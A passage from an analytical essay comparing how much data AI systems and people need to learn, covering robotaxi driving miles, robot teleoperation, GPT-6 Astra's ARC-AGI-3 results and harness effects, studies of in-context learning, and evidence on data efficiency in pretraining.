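|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | 10 million | 11,000 to 17,000 times | 4 times |
| Waymo | 300 million | 330,000 to 500,000 times | 110 times |
| Tesla customers | 10 billion | 11 to 17 million times | 3,600 times |

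The ratio thus ranges from four to 17 million, depending on the fleet and on whether the teenager's childhood counts. Neither fleet's total measures how much data a car needs to learn to drive. Waymo's total covers only trips with nobody at the wheel, which its cars made when they could already drive. It leaves out earlier tests with safety drivers and billions of simulated miles. Tesla's total must include a lot of uneventful driving that taught the system almost nothing.

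The standard of driving also differs. Waymo says, based on its safety data, that its cars are making roads safer where they operate. Few people would say the same of a teenager after 30 hours of practice. A driverless service also has to cope with situations that arise once in a million miles. A teenager won't meet many of those in 900 miles of practice, but can often handle them sensibly using what they already know about people, weather and heavy objects.

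Byrnes's thought experiment avoids most of these problems by giving the machine 18 years of other experience before its 30 hours of driving. He expects people to say that nobody has built such a system only because it would be too large for a car's computer or too expensive to run, and he rejects both explanations.

Knoche does consider the car's computer a major factor. He argues that any given computer limits how reliably a car can drive, and that more miles only bring the car closer to that limit. Exceeding it might take better hardware.

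But the limit applies only to the network that steers the car, so the network that learns from the real miles can be much larger. A company could train an enormous model in a data centre on a small amount of real driving, then have it teach a smaller model using simulated trips. So small car computers could explain why the cars drive less well than they might, but they are a weaker explanation for why the companies needed so much data. They also wouldn't prevent someone from running Byrnes's experiment on a server with a simulated car.

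Knoche's own forecast also has AI needing far more practice than a teenager. He thinks a much larger EfficientZero might need two years of driving, which is about 580 times a teenager's 30 hours if he means two years at the wheel. Byrnes is therefore right that today's methods can't turn general experience into driving skill as quickly as a teenager can. His argument is less convincing as evidence that the solution must be very unlike deep learning, because a company that can collect millions of miles of driving has little reason to look for a way to learn from 900.

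### Teaching robots by remote control

Because robot developers don't have millions of customers producing data for them, they often rely on teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and movements. Developers had recorded millions of hours by June 2026, but according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that was not enough for open-ended work, and each million hours takes about 500 people a year of work to record.

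If a person can do a job by controlling an unfamiliar robot after a few hours of practice, the robot's arms and motors are good enough, so the problem lies in the software. If the person needed ten hours, a million hours of robot demonstrations is 100,000 times as much. But the person already knows how a cup behaves and only has to learn how the controls move the arm. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and counting all of that experience would reduce the ratio to about ten. Unlike the driving figures, this ratio is a minimum, because the robots haven't yet reached the person's level of skill.

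Robots can also learn by trial and error, but this can take even more practice. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million actions to learn to turn objects of many shapes using camera images. At ten actions a second, that would take about four months without a break. Simulation makes that much practice feasible, but they point out that housework is hard to simulate.

Model-based methods do much better on simple simulated bodies. With direct readings of a four-legged figure's position and movement, EfficientZero V2 learned to make it walk in 100,000 actions, scoring 926 out of 1,000. It scored only 433 when working from images, even after 200,000 actions. A real robot usually needs cameras to find the things it handles, so the image result is probably the better guide to how robots would perform.

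Video might provide much of what robots now learn from teleoperation. If Dreamer 4's result with 100 hours of recorded actions carried over to robots, developers could teach a robot how objects behave from ordinary video and use demonstrations mainly to teach it the controls. Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on recordings of a real robot, and people could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects and turn over a bowl. The researchers didn't report whether a real robot could learn these tasks from the simulator. Learning from ordinary video would be harder for a robot than for an agent in Minecraft, because most videos show human hands instead of robot grippers and don't record how hard anyone is pressing.

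## Learning a new task within one session

The robots and game-playing agents changed their weights as they practised. A trained language model can also learn a new task without changing its weights, as the best models did in the 12 games that Botos and colleagues used. AI has come closest to people in how efficiently it learns within a session, and by one careful measure it overtook them in September 2026.

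### How a model learns with fixed weights

A language model calculates

$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the context is everything in the session so far. Training changes $\theta$. During a session only the context changes, so anything the model learns has to come through it.

A Transformer does this with a mechanism called attention. As the network processes each token, it compares that token with the earlier ones and draws in information from those that seem relevant. Suppose a user mentions that a "dax" is a cup with two handles, and 50 pages later asks how many handles six daxes have. When the network reaches the word "daxes", attention retrieves information from the definition, and the model can answer 12.

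Models that reason in text also add to their own context. In an unfamiliar game, such a model might press a key, see a block turn, and write down that the key rotates blocks. It can then use this to choose its next move, and revise the rule if it proves wrong.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has already worked out.

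The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures with goals. They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions the AI takes, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

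$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The score is the square of the human baseline's number of actions divided by the AI's. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 percent instead of 50, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1 percent. A cap slightly above 100 percent keeps one very short solution from distorting the total, and later levels count for more than early ones.

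To set the baseline, the foundation paid about 500 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Around ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. The foundation therefore switched to the median player. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

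That median includes only people who completed the level. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Unfinished levels earn nothing, so a typical person would score below 100 percent.

### From under 1 percent to fewer actions than people

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5 percent. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gives lower scores for the next models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.

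On September 3, the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In another run that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

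Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. It now finds that this is true of brute-force programs but not of the best models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the positions and lengths of several moving parts, then used it to plan which parts to extend or shorten. In a separate test, the foundation let Astra run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked the program's predictions against the screen. Astra wrote these world models as text or code within a single session, whereas Dreamer and EfficientZero store the world models they learn in their weights.

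### Why thinking is free and moves are not

Under the benchmark's rules, only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and retries that it works through internally don't count. This makes sense for a measure of sample efficiency, because only moves produce new experience. It also lets researchers compare brains and computers without deciding how much thinking in one equals how much in the other.

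But the rule lets an AI improve its score by using more computation. Astra scored 99.9 percent in a run that cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. The dispute between Knoche and Byrnes over imagined practice applies here too, since a model can try out many moves in its reasoning before it makes one.

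The human testers also had less reason than Astra to save moves. They had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned their bonus by finishing, however many actions they used. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a second, so it often made more sense than stopping to think. This difference in incentives probably explains some of Astra's lead. The result is still remarkable, because standard deep learning agents have often needed hundreds or thousands of times as many actions as people in similar games.

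### What the two harnesses show about memory

With the standard harness, Astra's visible reply carries over to the next move but its private reasoning doesn't, so its reply has to include anything it will need later. The other harness keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long, using features that OpenAI offers to any developer. The table shows Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning.

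| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved between moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the better memory and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness and reasoning at maximum effort. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so much of the benefit probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the session. In games that both set-ups solved, the one with better memory also used 49 percent fewer tokens, perhaps because Astra didn't have to work out the same things again.

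The run that preserved Astra's reasoning seems fairer for comparing its learning with a person's, because the human testers didn't forget their train of thought after every move. The standard harness also tests how well a model takes notes, which is a useful skill, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. Comparisons between models need the same harness. On the standard one, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. News reports often compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent instead, which came from the run that preserved its reasoning.

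The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses, because their designers can build in strategies that the model should have found itself. Researchers at Duke University developed one harness using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. OpenAI's harness doesn't seem to have this problem, since Astra earned almost full marks with it on the test's 55 private games. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the harness's changes don't specifically target the benchmark.

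### The limits of the result and Chollet's new forecast

The foundation doesn't consider Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of a job or a conversation. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive and is pleased that it builds symbolic world models, an approach he has long recommended. He expects it to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks but offers no test results.

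Some of Astra's skill may also come from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects that models practised this way for its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Developers can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the solutions, so that it already knows what it was supposed to learn during the test. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions would help little, but practice could still make a model better at working out unfamiliar games. Greenblatt recommends this kind of training to make models learn faster. If OpenAI used it, Astra would still learn efficiently within a session, but only after a lot of earlier practice.

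Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward in response to the result. He said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese news report that doesn't give a new date. Under the foundation's learning-based definition of AGI, earlier AGI also means earlier human-level sample efficiency.

His change of mind is significant because he had doubted that language models could adapt well to new problems. In April, the foundation's paper, which he co-wrote, still described machines that adapt efficiently enough to make paradigm-shifting discoveries as "well outside our reach". But he has underestimated progress once, so he may not be a reliable guide to when AGI will arrive.

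### Two studies in which people learned faster

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested learning from one to four examples. In the task, called the number game, a player sees numbers that share a hidden concept and judges whether other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it. After one example, people tended to accept nearby numbers and numbers that fit a simple rule, such as multiples of 5, whereas OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the example itself.

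The researchers compared both with a Bayesian model, which weighs every possible concept $h$ against the examples $X$:

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, or how plausible the concept seemed before the examples. $P(X \mid h)$ is the chance of drawing these examples if the concept is right, and it is higher for concepts that contain fewer numbers, as long as they include the examples. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 but 50 even numbers up to 100, so the examples are $(50/6)^2$, or about 70, times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers".

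People's answers were closer to the full Bayesian model than o1-mini's were. o1-mini's answers best matched a version with no prior, which picks the concept that makes the examples most likely. If the only example is 10, that concept is the number 10 alone. After four examples, o1-mini's answers fitted the full model about as well as people's did.

This is fairly weak evidence about current AI. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, which generalised less well than o1-mini, but all four models date from 2024. The prompts encouraged them to give direct yes-or-no answers. A single example also doesn't determine a concept, so a player who accepts only 10 hasn't made a mistake. The study measured how closely the models' guesses resembled people's, which isn't quite the same as how quickly the models can learn a correct rule.

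Newer models took part in a study by Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*. The researchers used 72 videos about 12 chess openings, 48 for learning and the rest for writing test questions. An AI system turned the lessons into a book in several steps:

1. It wrote questions about moments in the videos and kept those that the language model got wrong.
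2. It wrote a first version of the book from the videos' pictures and subtitles.
3. It tested the language model with the book, rewrote the chapters behind any wrong answers, and kept a change only if the score improved.

To answer a new question, the model looks through the table of contents and opens three chapters. Its weights never change. The results table shows how many of the 110 test questions each model answered correctly.

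| Model | Without the book | With the book from 48 videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 55% |

The book also helped in actual play. GPT-5.2 with the book played GPT-5.2 without it and had the better position after three moves in 69 percent of games. A similar book about Photoshop raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 21 to 50 percent.

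Zhao and colleagues took the chess test themselves and needed fewer videos than the models did. A few lessons were enough, and often one good one was. Their scores stayed above the models' average. The researchers call this a small-scale reference, not a representative estimate of human performance, and they had also designed the test. None of the models they tested was as recent as Astra. Still, the study is consistent with the view that people learn more from each lesson than models do, at least when a model has to learn through notes.

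### Learning that depends on pretraining and stays out of the weights

The models had already learned from trillions of tokens, which is the main objection to counting any of this as human-like learning. Astra's result therefore gives no evidence of better pretraining efficiency, and small models trained on about as many words as a child encounters can hardly learn from their context at all. But adults also come to the games with decades of experience, and we still count their quick learning as real.

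Chollet's measure of intelligence counts only the prior knowledge that is useful for the task. ARC-AGI-3's designers minimized the knowledge that helps with its tasks, so most of what Astra has read about law or medicine shouldn't count against it. What it has learned about solving problems probably should count, but nobody has calculated how much that is.

The objection matters less for AGI by output, because a company pays for pretraining only once. Astra strengthens the case that the first AGI could combine inefficient pretraining with very efficient learning during use.

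The objection is stronger for what happens after the session. Someone who learns a game on Monday will usually be better at it on Friday, but Astra would have to start again unless it had its notes or the old session. Changing the weights may also be important for deeper learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people rework their existing concepts around a new one, whereas a model with fixed weights can only add text, which it interprets through the concepts it already has.

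Models can change their weights during a session too. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on the few examples that come with a puzzle before it answers. An entry that used this method reached 53.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 private test in the foundation's 2024 contest. In 2025, a model with four billion parameters won on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24 percent, using both test-time training and artificial practice puzzles. OpenAI reports 95 percent for Astra on ARC-AGI-2. Because Astra is far larger than the contest entry, the two scores are weak evidence about which method is better, but they suggest that a strong enough model can solve short puzzles without updating its weights.

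### Whether notes can replace continual learning

Repeatedly updating a large model's weights while people use it is expensive, so many researchers are trying to improve its external memory instead. One example is the chess book, which had some advantages over human memory because GPT-5.2 wrote it once and the other models could use it immediately. At the prices of a cheaper model, processing a video costs about 38 cents.

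OpenAI is doing something similar with Codex, its programming tool. When a long session filled the context, earlier models summarised it, and each summary could lose details such as why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes from one context to the next and search the earlier text for anything it didn't write down. OpenAI also tested how well Astra finds one of several similar items in texts of up to a million tokens. It scored 96.3 percent on the longest texts, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding a passage is easier than drawing conclusions from the whole text. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than Sol at reasoning over long contexts.

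The chess study shows some of the difficulties with relying on notes. When the model chose three chapters, they included one about the right opening only half the time. Letting Gemini 3 Flash open five chapters instead of three helped while the book was short, but lowered its score once the book covered all 48 videos:

| Chapters opened | Book from 12 videos | Book from 48 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 55% | 72% |
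| Five | 58% | 66% |

More notes can therefore make the useful ones harder to find. The book was about 5.7 times shorter than the videos' subtitles. If six months of office work came to ten million tokens and notes shortened it by the same factor, they would still take up almost 1.8 million tokens. A model could search them, but it would need something to search for, whereas an experienced employee often notices a problem without looking for it.

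Notes are probably enough for work that people can learn in a few hours and explain in writing, but it is much less clear whether they are enough for a job that takes months to learn. People who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes, so Astra's success there is weak evidence about whether models can acquire the months of local knowledge that Patel worries about. Greenblatt's impression that a model's understanding of a code base soon levels off is another reason for doubt. A better test would give people and models the same unfamiliar job for several months and let the models take notes freely. If the models were still improving at the end, they would have much less need to learn by changing their weights.

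## Whether training is becoming more data efficient

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games within minutes, but only after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of skill falls several-fold a year, but the evidence, most of which is about pretraining, suggests that the amount models learn from each token has improved much more slowly. The fall in compute therefore probably overstates progress towards human sample efficiency.

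### Cheaper training can use just as much data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 200 billion tokens therefore uses

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times (2 \times 10^{11}) = 1.2 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations.}$$

A developer could halve this in several ways. A network that used only half its parameters for each token would need half the compute, but it would still read 200 billion tokens. Better text might teach the model as much in 100 billion tokens, although the algorithm would learn no more than before from any given page. A better learning algorithm might need only 100 billion tokens of the old text. Only the better algorithm would make the learner itself more sample efficient. (The bill can also fall because chips get cheaper, which changes none of these numbers.)

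A forecast of how many tokens the first AGI will need should include gains from better text, since a developer who replaces ten poor web pages with one good explanation needs less text. Those gains should be left out of a comparison with the brain, because giving a child better books doesn't improve the child's brain.

Some of the better training text comes from other models, which makes it harder to count how much data a model needed. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of an earlier model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so a fair count of DistilBERT's data would include BERT's training data.

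Using more data can even reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher because it was smaller and trained on more text, which made it much more compute efficient but less data efficient.

### Better recipes and better text

Patel and Han tried to separate the two sources of progress in an experiment published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They then trained new models, combining old and new recipes with old and new text.

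They used five compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, and looked for the best model size at each. They compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Comparing loss would have been misleading, because how easily a model predicts a given text depends on the text it was trained on. From the scores, they calculated how much less compute a newer training recipe or text collection needed to match an older one.

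| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Reduction in compute | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Newer text | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Both together | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better text therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. The last row is surprising because the newest recipe on the newest text cut compute by a factor of only about 15, while independent savings would multiply to about 44. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But compute savings don't necessarily multiply when the effects on test scores add.

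The recipe figure is the one that bears on the learning algorithm, and it is a saving in compute. When developers keep model size and data in proportion, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the saving in tokens is roughly

$$\sqrt{3.7} \approx 1.9.$$

By this rough conversion, six years of published improvements to training recipes halved the text a model needs. At that pace, a 100,000-fold improvement would take about a century. Progress could speed up, since developers had plenty of text in those years and little reason to use less of it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about seven billion words in 2019, and by 2025 Meta was training Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, more than 4,000 times as much.

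The experiment has serious limits. Its largest runs used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. Small models benefit a lot from filtering because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can take in nearly everything, and may do worse if strict filtering means training on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also argue that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Older recipes tended to break down as models grew, which small runs can't show.

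Some of the twelvefold gain probably also reflects how well the newer text suited the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, medical papers and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile is newer. The tests were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and reading patents does little to help a model answer those.

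### Gains that grow with scale

Other estimates of progress are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about three- to fourfold a year. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter has a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The writer finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, and suggests that much of the gain comes from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

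Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the second effect with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations one year and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ the next. The old algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, so the gain looks like a bit more than threefold. With the first year's smaller compute budget, the gain from the new algorithms might have been only 2.5-fold.

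In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. By extending such trends to the largest training runs, they accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23 times a year. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained.

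Nearly all of this came from two changes, the move to Transformers and Chinchilla's move to smaller models trained on more text. The second change made training less data efficient, so the 6,930 figure doesn't measure a gain in sample efficiency. The figure is also very uncertain, because it relies on extrapolating trends from experiments of at most $10^{18}$ operations to $10^{23}$.

The two studies measured different things, although Gundlach and colleagues appear to credit almost all the improvement to algorithms and Patel and Han appear to credit most of it to data. Gundlach and colleagues used loss, which may not capture much of the gain in test performance from better training text. Their period also includes the arrival of the Transformer, while every recipe Patel and Han tried already used one. One of the co-authors has said that the unexplained factor of three isn't necessarily due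 to data, and that their method leaves out many improvements that matter in practice.

### OpenAI's loss record

Both studies extrapolate from models far smaller than the ones companies sell. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well each of the company's leading models predicts code from OpenAI's private codebase before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

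In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 40 percent after the first three words, its loss on that word is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. The published figure is the average loss over all the tokens in the test. Reversing the calculation on that average gives the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token.

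| Point in OpenAI's record | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The first three losses come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The steps in loss look small for such large differences in ability, which is one reason it is hard to convert a fall in loss into a gain in skill.

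Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the record, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

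A sudden improvement in the learning algorithm would produce a curve like this, but so would several other things. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Measuring sample efficiency would also require the number of tokens each model learned from, which neither the chart nor the commentary on it gives.

### A breakthrough or a catch-up

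*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, gives the least exciting explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements and its supply of chips kept growing, and that it then fixed the problem and applied everything at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would also have left time for another very large training run. gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to improve on, not as a certainty.

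The earlier data support gw's view. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the faster progress in 2026 made up for those slow years, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace. From late 2022 to November 2026, the two fitted rates average about 0.05 a year, around twice the old rate and a third of the new one.

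A catch-up could still include better learning algorithms, but it would also include larger models and probably more text, and the loss record doesn't show how much each contributed. The record also doesn't rule out that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research.

The test may exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss would look worse than it should from GPT-4o onwards. That would hide some progress in 2024 and make the curve look flatter before the break. The tokenizer change couldn't explain the drop in 2026, when the new tokenizer had been in use for well over a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that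 its test set is small.

The test consists of code, so the mixture of training text also affects the loss. A developer who replaced some of the novels and news in the training data with code would probably get a lower loss on this test without changing how the model learns. Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices behind progress in pretraining.

### Anthropic's curve

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the same kind of record for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR reads the record as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That earlier decline is fairly good evidence for gw's explanation, because if the whole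 field had been stuck until somebody found a better way to learn, Anthropic's loss should have been flat as well.

The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Each company uses its own code, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.2 on a certain word. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6.

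Kaplan's larger objection to loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have about the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an Anthropic index of capabilities, according to The Rupture Brief. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for the later o3, which also has roughly the same loss. The extra ability came largely from further training after similar pretraining. Loss is therefore a poor measure of adaptation efficiency, an area where companies spend heavily on expert-written tasks.

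The break of February 2026 does not appear in either METR's or Epoch AI's capability index. METR suggests this may be because models can think at length before answering the tests behind the indexes, and some use that time better than others. Earlier models may have improved mainly at thinking, and the newest ones mainly at prediction. For now, the record is good evidence that pretraining is improving again but weak evidence that it needs less data.

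### Methods for scarce data

Experiments that fix the amount of training text, as BabyLM does, test more directly whether training is becoming more data efficient. Researchers have found several ways to get more from a limited supply of text.

The simplest way to get more out of limited text is to repeat it. Knoche notes that a model can train on the same text about four times and learn almost as much each time as it would from new text. After that, each pass adds less, because the model increasingly memorises particular sentences. A company with one trillion tokens can therefore train roughly as if it had four trillion.

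Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining makes a model write extra training text for itself. The method has four steps:

1. A program searches the collection for pairs of related documents, such as two articles about the same event.
2. The model learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. It then writes new documents based on the ones in the collection.
4. A fresh model trains on the original and the new documents together.

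The method takes no knowledge from a stronger model. The new documents can still help because ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and so makes little use of what documents have in common. At best, the method delivered 60 percent of the improvement that a model would get from 20 times as much unique text.

That is less than 60 percent of a 20-fold saving, because the first few doublings of the data help the most. If the loss from limited data follows the Chinchilla law, the method is worth $m$ times as much text, where

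$$1 - m^{-\beta} = 0.6\,(1 - 20^{-\beta}).$$

With the corrected exponent of 0.37, $m$ is about four. If each doubling helped equally, $m$ would be $20^{0.6}$, or about six.

Training first on the patterns of cellular automata seemed to make later learning from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Much of that advantage disappeared when Stern and colleagues chose better random starting weights, so the safest estimate is that this first stage of training saves little or nothing.

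The largest data savings come from using far more compute on the same text. Kim and colleagues reduced the data they needed by a factor of about five this way, and Mandal and colleagues by a factor of about 13.

### Multiplying the gains

Suppose, generously, that all these savings multiply.

| Method | Cautious saving | Optimistic saving |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the text | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | 4 | 6 |
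| Cellular automata | 1 | 1.6 |
| More compute on fixed text | 5 | 13 |
| All together | 80 | About 500 |

The headline gap in sample efficiency is a factor of 100,000 to a million. An 80-fold improvement in data efficiency would reduce it to between 1,250 and 12,500, and a 500-fold improvement would reduce it to between 200 and 2,000. Increasing model size might contribute another factor of about seven if the models started at the best size for their compute. The optimistic total would then be a 3,500-fold improvement, which would still leave a gap of between about 30 and almost 300.

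The true total is probably much smaller. Mandal and colleagues' method already repeats the text hundreds of times, so the optimistic column includes the saving from repetition twice. Kim and colleagues' estimate already assumes models of unlimited size. Savings that look separate can also shrink when developers combine them, as happened when Patel and Han combined the newest recipe with the newest text. Companies probably use some of these methods already. If a frontier model's 20 trillion tokens include repeats or synthetic text, that figure already reflects part of the saving.

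Two results provide a check on the total that doesn't require multiplying anything. Kim and colleagues worked with 200 million tokens, not far from the roughly 270 million a person takes in by age 18. They estimate that the best use of that text would match ordinary training on about one billion tokens. Mandal and colleagues started with 100 million tokens and matched ordinary training on about 1.3 billion. Both equivalents are well below the amount of text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and frontier models train on more than 10,000 times as much as either.

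These comparisons hold the model's loss or test scores constant, which is not the same as matching a person's abilities. They also cover only known methods. A new algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects could make the calculation irrelevant, but nothing in the public record of training so far looks like one.

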